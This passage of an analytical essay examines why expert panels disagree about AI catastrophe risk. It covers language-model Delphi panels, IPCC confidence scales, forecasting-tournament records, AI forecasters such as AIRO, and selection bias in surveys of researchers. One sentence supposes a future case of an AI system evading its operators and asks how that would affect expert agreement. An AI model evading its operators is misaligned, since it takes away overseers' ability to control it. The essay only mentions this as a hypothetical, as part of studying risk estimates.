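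For each expert, the team calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. A score of 1 would mean that the expert always gave wider ranges when further from the group, and a score of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The nine scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were noticeably less sure when their best guesses were far from the average, but for at least one expert, width and distance were almost unrelated.

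Even the correlation of 0.38 may be too high. The team appears to have used unscaled differences, so a question about hundreds of attempts produces both wider ranges and larger distances than a question about a probability. If the calculation mixed the two kinds of question, part of the correlation would come from the units. Dividing each range and distance by the size of the quantity would remove this problem.

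An expert who has seen something the others haven't should be both far from the group and fairly sure, so a low score isn't always a fault. Murray and colleagues recognise this and treat the score as a test only for people with equal access to the evidence. They also note that all nine experts could be far from the truth.

The experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the assumed AI system became more capable. This may well reflect ignorance, since nobody has seen what attackers would do with a system that solves the hardest tasks. But the spread of the probabilities stayed about the same as the tasks got harder, even though there was less evidence for those estimates too. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability can't go above 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Estimates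 of quantities and probabilities can therefore have very different spreads even when the experts know equally little about both.

Some of the spread probably came from carelessness. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI help was a third of the figure the team had supplied for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer on one factor for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. On a panel of nine, one such mistake can noticeably change the variance.

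### Panels of language models

A language model can answer the same 50 questions again with one piece of evidence removed, which human experts won't do. Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz use this ability in *Scalable Delphi*, which replaces the panelists with copies of a language model, each told to answer as a different specialist. Another copy mediates and summarises the answers between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz used three security benchmarks with published results to test the effect of evidence. They hid one AI system's score and had the simulated panel estimate it from the other systems' scores. When they removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the estimates correlated with the true scores at −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. With full information, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the gain came from the names of the AI systems, and descriptions of the benchmarks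 barely helped.

This is a good way to find out which evidence an estimate depends on. It doesn't show that missing evidence widens the spread, because the published results cover accuracy and not how far apart the panelists were. Other results suggest that the spread is a poor guide to whether evidence is missing. In the ransomware study, the first answers of simulated specialists running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task. After the mediator's summary, the difference fell to 0.5, though nobody had added any evidence. Different models given the same specialist's instructions differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the differences between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

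*Prompting for Policy* (2025) found an even more extreme case in forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. The middle half of its simulated forecasts usually spanned no more than a thousandth of a percentage point, about a hundredth of the range among human forecasters. Yet the simulated panel's errors were often about as large as the human panel's, and identical in seven of sixteen comparisons, so its near-perfect consensus gave almost no indication of how wrong the forecast might be. The sixteen comparisons may also overstate the model's accuracy, because its training data could have contained the outcomes for the years they covered.

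### A gap that came from one line of the questionnaire

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with simulated panels. With each of two models, four of the five simulated panelists gave initial estimates of the average ransom from a successful attack that were far below the human experts' estimates. According to the questionnaire, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question asked for the mean ransom across successful attacks, which could mean either the average among victims who pay or the average among all victims, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. The human experts had answered in terms of the first average, while most of the simulated panelists had started from the second.

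When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask explicitly about victims who pay, every simulated panelist's estimate for the weakest AI system came within 6% of $550,000. The panelists had disagreed about which victims to count, not about how much AI helps extortionists. For the strongest AI system, two panelists on one model still went as high as $1.4 million, so that part of the gap reflected a real disagreement.

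The discussion round made one panel's estimates worse. The only member who had read the question as intended started at $575,000, saw from the summary that the others were much lower, and moved to $275,000. An organiser could have taken the narrower spread as a sign of progress, even though the panel had lost its only right answer.

Another gap remained after inspection. When asked how many groups of attackers would be active if AI could solve the hardest tasks, the panel simulated by one model gave a median of 27, the human panel 30, and the panel simulated by the other model 175. Both simulated panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but they disagreed about how much those limits would matter. They had nearly the same evidence and gave nearly the same reasons, yet their medians differed by a factor of more than six, which suggests that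 they understood the problem differently.

Simulated panels are thus useful for finding faults in a questionnaire before experts spend time on it, and they can suggest which documents to put in the briefing. But they can't show how far human experts disagree or why, because five copies of one model share nearly everything they have learned. Models and people may also misread different words. The human panel read the ransom question as intended, so a fault that confuses a model may be harmless to people, and the reverse can also happen.

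### Rating evidence and agreement separately

Evidence and agreement can't substitute for each other, so the IPCC's 2010 guidance asks climate report authors to rate them on separate scales. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. A further scale expresses probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, and authors are supposed to use it only when they have enough to support a number.

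The nine combinations keep apart cases that a spread would mix together. The table gives my own examples for the four corners.

| | Low agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited evidence** | Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | Whether experts in 2100 will find today's safety tests crude |
| **Robust evidence** | What rising scores on software tasks mean for the wider economy | Whether AI systems now do longer software tasks than in 2023 |

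The top right corner is the most dangerous for a decision maker because a panel there looks as united as one in the bottom right. If the panel that agreed on 50 in the first table had used these scales, it would have had to report that it had little evidence.

The two scales partly overlap. Studies that contradict one another can lower both ratings, because consistency counts towards the quality of the evidence and contradictory studies usually lead authors to disagree. Authors must also judge for themselves what "medium" means. Still, a panel on AI risk could adopt the scales with very little extra work by asking each expert to rate the evidence before giving a probability.

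### When more evidence makes experts less sure

If a wide spread or range simply meant that evidence was missing, it should shrink as research accumulates. Studies of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets offer a rare chance to check this, because their organisers asked specialists about the same problem several years apart.

In 2013 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published a panel's estimates of how much melting and sliding ice would add to sea levels by 2100. The weighted median was 29 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. In 2019 Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and two colleagues published a larger study with 22 specialists. As *Scalable Delphi* describes, the specialists estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea under a low and a high path of warming. With 2°C of warming, the median for 2100 was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. With 5°C, the median was 51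 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

Bamber and colleagues concluded that the experts' uncertainty had grown, mainly about how the ice might move, even though observations and computer models had improved. The published totals support this only in part. Under 2°C of warming, the later figures are almost the same as those of 2013, and the large increase in spread appears under 5°C. The earlier study gave a single figure for 2100 rather than one for each warming scenario, and the two panels had different members, so some of the change may come from differences in the question and the choice of experts. The figures do clearly show that six years of research had not made the specialists noticeably more certain.

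New evidence can widen a range when it supports a possibility that people had given little weight. In 2016 two researchers argued that tall cliffs of ice could collapse under their own weight, and that Antarctica alone might then add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. Suppose an expert gives this mechanism a 10% chance. She expects a rise of 20 cm without it, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and a rise of 120 cm with it, with a standard deviation of 30 cm. By the law of total variance, her overall standard deviation is about 32 cm. If a new study raises the chance of the mechanism to 40%, her standard deviation rises to about 53 cm.

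She shouldn't have expected this. Suppose the only other possible result was that the study ruled the mechanism out and left her with a standard deviation of 5 cm. To be consistent, she must have given the study only a one-in-four chance of coming out as it did, and her variance would have fallen on average from about 1,010 cm² to about 710 cm². An expert who expects research to leave her less sure is already giving ranges that are too narrow. So when a whole field becomes less certain as evidence grows, either the evidence was surprising or the earlier ranges were too narrow.

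The same could easily happen with AI experts. A first clear case of an AI system evading its operators would add a great deal of evidence, but it might push their estimates of the risk of catastrophe further apart, as it would for Blake and Yael in the debate study. A regulator who was waiting for the experts to agree would then see the spread grow just as the evidence became useful.

### Telling the four sources apart

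An organiser who wants to know why a panel disagrees has to change one thing at a time. The table lists a test for each source of disagreement.

| Possible source | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings | Have experts restate the question and classify a few borderline cases, then clarify the wording | Experts classify the cases differently, and clarification narrows the spread |
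| Different evidence | Have everyone list their main evidence, then share it without the estimates | The spread narrows once everyone has the same evidence |
| Different models or priors | Ask for estimates that assume a particular result or scenario | Experts still differ when they assume the same facts |
| Different values | Describe outcomes in plain counts of deaths or dollars, and ask separately how bad each kind of error would be | Predicted counts agree, but ratings or recommended actions don't |

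The test of wording comes first because the other three tests can't be interpreted until everyone is answering the same question. As in any test of discussion, a comparison group that answers again with nothing changed would show how much answers drift by themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys of one panel, such as LEAP, may help to separate real changes of mind from this kind of noise.

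For example, the five experts' answers on AI catastrophe have a variance of 6.4 when measured in log-odds, a scale on which the gap between 0.1% and 1% is large. Suppose the organiser finds that the expert at 60% had included a pandemic that terrorists start with AI's help, which the question was meant to exclude, and that this expert's answer to the intended question is 10%. The variance falls to about 3.8. If the expert at 0.1% then reads a test result that the other four already knew about and moves to 0.5%, the variance falls to 2.1. Two thirds of the original variance would then have come from a misread question and a test result one expert hadn't seen, rather than from evidence that nobody has.

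The answers are now 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. This changes little for the regulator whose $1 billion rule is worth its cost above 2%, because two answers are still below 2% and three are above it.

Conditional estimates, like those Rosenberg and colleagues used to score cruxes, can then show whether the remaining disagreement reflects *missing* evidence. If the experts at 1% and 5% can name a study that is feasible in the next few years and would bring their estimates close together whatever it found, evidence is missing and the regulator knows which study to fund. If neither can think of a study that would change their estimate much, more research funding is unlikely to settle the matter before the regulator has to decide.

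## Whether accuracy on short-range AI questions shows whom to believe on long-range risk

A regulator who can't wait for a decisive study may instead compare the experts' forecasting records. If the expert whose estimate is 5% has forecast recent AI progress well and the one whose estimate is 1% has forecast it badly, the regulator might also trust the better forecaster more about 2050. Cooke's seed questions rely on a similar idea. Enough AI forecasts now have known outcomes to test how useful this approach is.

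### Scoring the tournament of 2022

Experts and superforecasters failed to persuade one another in the 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology.

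The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
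|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The AI results surprised both groups, but superforecasters much more. On climate technology, superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Perhaps experts tend to be enthusiastic about their own technology,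 and AI happened to progress fast enough to justify it.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse and would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

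The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of long-range risk this century. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it does not support believing one side over the other because of its short-range record.

The lack of a significant correlation between accuracy and estimates of risk is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant, and luck in the scores weakens any real correlation. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. The scores also mix subjects, so someone who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen looks average. A correlation between accuracy and low estimates of risk would have been hard to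 interpret anyway, because a person who always expects nothing much to happen will do well on questions about unlikely events and will also give catastrophe a low probability.

### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

AI systems passed some of the LEAP panelists' newer forecasts within months. In late 2025, the panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The 2026 question therefore cannot resolve below 33%.

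The miss is clear, but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, and a model that would solve 20% of such problems in the long run has about a one in six chance of solving at least that many. The question also counts the best score by any model, which tends to favor lucky results. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI systems had already solved.

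By May 2026, METR's 80% time horizon had passed only the public's forecast for the end of the year. It was still slightly below the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours, but even at the slower historical growth rate it would pass six hours by the end of December, so the experts' forecast will very probably also be too low.

Forecasters have responded to such surprises. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median superforecaster now expects general intelligence in 2047, three years earlier than the median expert, and an eight-hour time horizon in 2028, two years earlier. Many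 superforecasters have changed the views they held in 2022, so reasons to discount those views may not apply to their current ones.

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, compared more of these groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that over 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts somewhat less. He thinks only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

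He gives examples of AI progress outpacing forecasts, including one of his own. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, though checking it fully may take years.

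Still, the timing of Todd's comparison biases it. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for the end of December can prove too low by October but can't yet prove too high. Anyone who checks forecasts before their deadline will mostly find underestimates. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but nobody could score it in October.

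Todd's verdict also depends on which questions he chose. Most of his numbers concern maths, software and revenue, where AI has advanced quickly. He mentions that he and most other forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, but he gives this success little weight. The company leaders made public statements whose wording and deadlines vary, while superforecasters answered fixed questions with medians and ranges, so the result depends heavily on which statements one picks. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades the most prominent public predictions, counts one success among five settled forecasts. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Both verdicts can be right, because the Ledger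 counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would count it as nearly right.

A survey by the website AI Digest avoids the timing problem because its organisers waited until the end of 2025 to score it. The site recruited 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media, mostly people early in their careers in AI. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The table shows some of the results Epoch AI published.

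| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard maths problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
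| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These respondents underestimated AI on two of the five benchmarks, were very close on two and overestimated it on one. Some of them had an advantage on FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. But they were about right on FrontierMath, and they made their forecasts well before Todd and most of LEAP's panelists, who underestimated progress on it.

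A group worried about AI risk forecast benchmarks well, but no sceptical group answered the same questions, so the survey can't show whether worried people forecast better than others. Within the worried group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference could be due to chance.

### From slow forecasts to low estimates of risk

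Someone might argue from these records that low estimates of AI risk are too low. The people who give them expected slow progress and were wrong, so they probably still underestimate what AI will be able to do. Because more capable systems are more dangerous, the argument goes, they also underestimate the chance of catastrophe, and we should move our estimates towards those of the people who anticipated the progress.

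The tournament's record favours the experts, but how strongly depends on whether its four AI outcomes were independent. If they were, we can multiply the probabilities each group gave them, which yields 0.20% for the experts and 0.0031% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1. If all four outcomes instead followed from the single fact that AI progress was fast, the fair comparison is closer to the groups' average probabilities of 24.6% and 9.7%, a ratio of only 2.5 to 1.

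The lower figure is probably more accurate. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and Epoch AI suggests they may reflect a single underlying capability. Todd also says many of his misses came from the same uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue.

The difference could decide what the regulator does. The $1 billion rule discussed earlier was worth its cost if there was more than a 25% chance that the expert at 5% was right rather than the one at 1%. If the regulator puts that chance at 15% to begin with, and the two experts' records resemble those of the tournament's experts and superforecasters, evidence of 2.5 to 1 raises it to 31% and evidence of 65 to 1 raises it to 92%. Both are enough to justify the rule, but at 31% the regulator would reject it after all if it gave the record a little less weight. It has good reason to do so, because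 this calculation assumes that whoever is right about benchmarks is equally likely to be right about catastrophe.

Short-range accuracy is only a limited guide to whom to believe on long-range risk, partly because forecasters can correct their errors about the pace of progress. Todd had treated a rise in a score from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, but a steady trend that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would also take it from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he fixed this mistake and accepted the faster trend. A past error is therefore weaker evidence about a forecaster's present estimate than it seems. Also, no forecaster's record covers a period as long as the one from now to 2050, and the trend may speed up or stall in that time.

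The larger gap is between capability and harm. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the experts estimated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant, and with rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table combines medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) with the unconditional medians the Institute published later.

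| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

We can use these figures to calculate how much a change of mind about capabilities should change an expert's estimate of risk. Suppose an expert accepts the 2050 risks of 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, treats every future that isn't rapid as slow, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. If a run of surprising benchmark scores raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the risk rises to 3.4%, which crosses the regulator's 2% threshold and makes the correction worth making.

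Different expectations about the speed of AI progress can't explain most of the disagreement about risk. If rapid progress multiplies the risk by five, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't go above 0.5% after becoming certain that progress will be rapid. The worried participants in the 2023 debates were still at 20%. Most of that gap has to come from different views about what very capable AI systems will do, which benchmarks don't test. The factor of five may also overstate the effect of capability, because developers may compete more carelessly when progress is rapid.

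### The best replies on each side

Instead of appealing to their own record, worried experts can make the better argument that some sceptics gave slow progress as a reason for their low estimates. A participant who wrote in 2022 that recent AI progress was mostly hype should raise his estimate by his own reasoning, whether or not he thinks the worried experts forecast well. The argument also applies to those experts, who underestimated AI too, though less badly. So it is a better reason for everyone to raise their estimates a little than for choosing between the groups.

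Sceptics can answer that capabilities were never the main thing they disagreed about. In the 2023 debates, both sides thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux for either side. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds, and a higher maths score does not demonstrate dangerous behaviour. They can also say that the last few years look much as they expected, with very fast progress on tests and little visible change in the economy.

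That last point supports the sceptics less than it appears to, since most worried people didn't expect a catastrophe by 2026 either. AI Digest's respondents, who were unusually worried about AI, underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from "medium" to "high" in 2025. They put it at only 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. The rating concerns what a model could help people do, not actual harm, but it is more closely related to harm than a programming score is.

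On balance, a good record of forecasting AI benchmark results is a reason to trust someone's view of how fast AI will advance. Because the pace of progress affects the risk of catastrophe, that record should also modestly change an estimate of the risk. It is a poor reason to adopt the person's other views about risk.

### Language models as forecasters

Computer programs now raise the same problem, because they have excellent records on questions that resolve soon. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, and one from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. In September an AI system won the seasonal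 Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points.

The comparison with superforecasters is open to some doubt, partly because the Institute last asked them for forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from those. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code, notes that the superforecasters' overall score gives 57 resolved questions from prediction platforms the same total weight as 521 questions generated from data series, so each of the 57 counts about nine times as much. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in finding faults, but its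 *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reasonably objects that the resolved questions lean towards the shortest time horizons.

The Institute uses such models for long-range forecasts in its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which opened on 11 September 2026. Harford described AIRO as a way to learn about large disasters from smaller ones. It uses the four models with the highest eligible scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Each model estimates the probabilities of many disasters over periods from six months to the end of the century, and the dashboard shows the median estimate.

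The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the models' median probability that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. (Harford's figure for 2050 was below 5%, perhaps because the Institute regularly reruns the forecasts.) The models' 6% for 2050 is therefore higher than even the median LEAP expert's forecast under rapid progress.

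For 2050, the lowest of the four answers was Opus 5's 1.5% and the highest was GPT-6 Astra's 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the middle two answers average 6%, and neither can be below 4.5% because neither is above 7.5%. Three of the answers are therefore high enough for the regulator to adopt the $1 billion rule, and one is too low. This majority is weak evidence, since the four models come from only two companies and probably learned from much the same text. ForecastBench can't show whether 1.5% or 7.5% is the better answer either, because it contains no catastrophes, and a record on ordinary questions can't verify skill at forecasting very rare events.

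The Institute argues that the models' accuracy gives some reason to take their risk forecasts seriously. How strong a reason depends on how quickly the accuracy fades as the questions become less ordinary, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks researchers now need to find out. When the Institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. AIRO relies on such questions for one of its features, in which the models estimate the risk again assuming that AI capabilities in six months are at the high end of what they expect. Under that assumption, the median risk by 2030 is 1.42 times as high.

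A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. A bad economy can make voters elect the opposition and then continue under the new government, so a forecast that the economy will be poor if the opposition wins is little evidence about the effects of the opposition's policies. To test models on real causes, researchers at the Institute are using a computer strategy game in which, unlike in the history of AI, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

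The biggest problem for AIRO is that models' forecasts of AI progress have gone wrong in the same way as people's. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Anyone who thinks superforecasters underestimate the risk of catastrophe because they underestimate AI capabilities should think AIRO's 6% is too low for the same reason.

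### What 2030 could add

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but some of them will provide little evidence about risk. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1, because they gave that outcome a 99% chance and the experts gave it 91%. Either way, the question mostly concerns capability and how one person uses a term.

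Questions about harm would be more useful. In LEAP's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. These figures imply a probability of about 16% by 2031, and the superforecasters' figures imply about 18%, so the outcome would do little to show which group is more accurate. It could still show which individuals are more accurate, if organisers compare panelists who gave high estimates of catastrophe with those who gave low ones.

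The MIT panel's forecasts can also be checked by 2030. The panel gave each of 18 risks a probability of 10% or more of leading to a catastrophe by then. If none does, the result will favour a sceptic who gave them a combined probability of 1%, by 6.6 to 1 if the risks are independent but only by about 1.3 to 1 if they all come from the same few events. The organisers should therefore ask the panel for a combined probability before the outcomes are known.

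Government action would also be some evidence of whom to believe, because sceptics and worried experts disagree about how well societies will respond to danger. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both give a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

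LEAP's question about cybercrime comes closest to what the regulator needs, because it separates harm from capability. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Once it is clear how fast AI progressed, the organisers can score only the forecasts that assumed that speed. An expert who misjudged the speed can therefore still score well by correctly predicting how much damage AI of a given ability does. Reported fraud is very different from the death of a tenth of humanity, but a record on several such questions would test how well experts predict the harm from a given capability, which benchmark scores cannot test.

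## How the choice of experts changes the answer

It will take years to build up records that show who predicts AI harm well. Until then, estimates will depend heavily on whom an organiser invites. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts had put to AI researchers in 2023, about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers.

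An audience differs from an expert panel, but expert panels are also partly made up of people who were interested enough to come. The comparison is imperfect because the Harvard question was asked more than two years later, had an extra phrase in brackets, and offered ranges instead of a blank box. The median answer was "40–60%", which some people may choose when they have no idea.

### What insiders know, and how they became insiders

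The best reason to ask people who work for AI developers is that they use systems months before anyone else. This advantage may be growing. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems that are good at coding or research for internal use. If they are right, a panel of outsiders will be judging technology that is already out of date. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Outsiders could only guess at this from published results.

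A person who thinks AI will soon stall is unlikely to apply to a company that plans to build general intelligence. Beliefs also affect who stays. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in an interview filmed by the nonprofit Palisade Research that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks of AI. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. A panel of current safety staff will therefore contain few people who think the danger is imaginary or that nobody can reduce it from inside a company.

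An employer can also influence experts' answers, though in which direction is hard to say. Staff may play down a danger that could lead to regulation, or exaggerate the power of a product. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Colleagues read the same internal documents and forecasts, so ten of them may be repeating one argument.

Insiders' public estimates are high, but they cover different time frames and conditions. Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several others. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gives more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years without regulation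 or a coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledges that the people who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but they can't show what a typical employee thinks.

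### Researchers who publish

AI Impacts chooses its experts by where they have published. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its fourth survey. As Portfolio describes, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

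In December 2024, these researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment a mean probability of 18.3% and a median of 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. Of the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply, and those who did may have been more worried about AI than those who didn't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes several checks on the 2023 wave, which had a very similar design and a 15% response rate. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human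 machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

This last check is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the 5%. But if people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same answer as people who had, the 5% may not reflect much expertise.

The check gives more assurance about the median than about the mean. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 5% and 100 put it at 50%, so the true mean is 9.5%. If the worried researchers are five times as likely to reply, the survey's mean will be 21%, but its median will still be 5%. The 18% that some newspapers quote is a mean, so selective replies can distort it more easily than the median.

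A milder bias would not overturn the main finding. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be 34% instead of 51%. The median would fall below 10%, but a third of the field would still see a serious risk.

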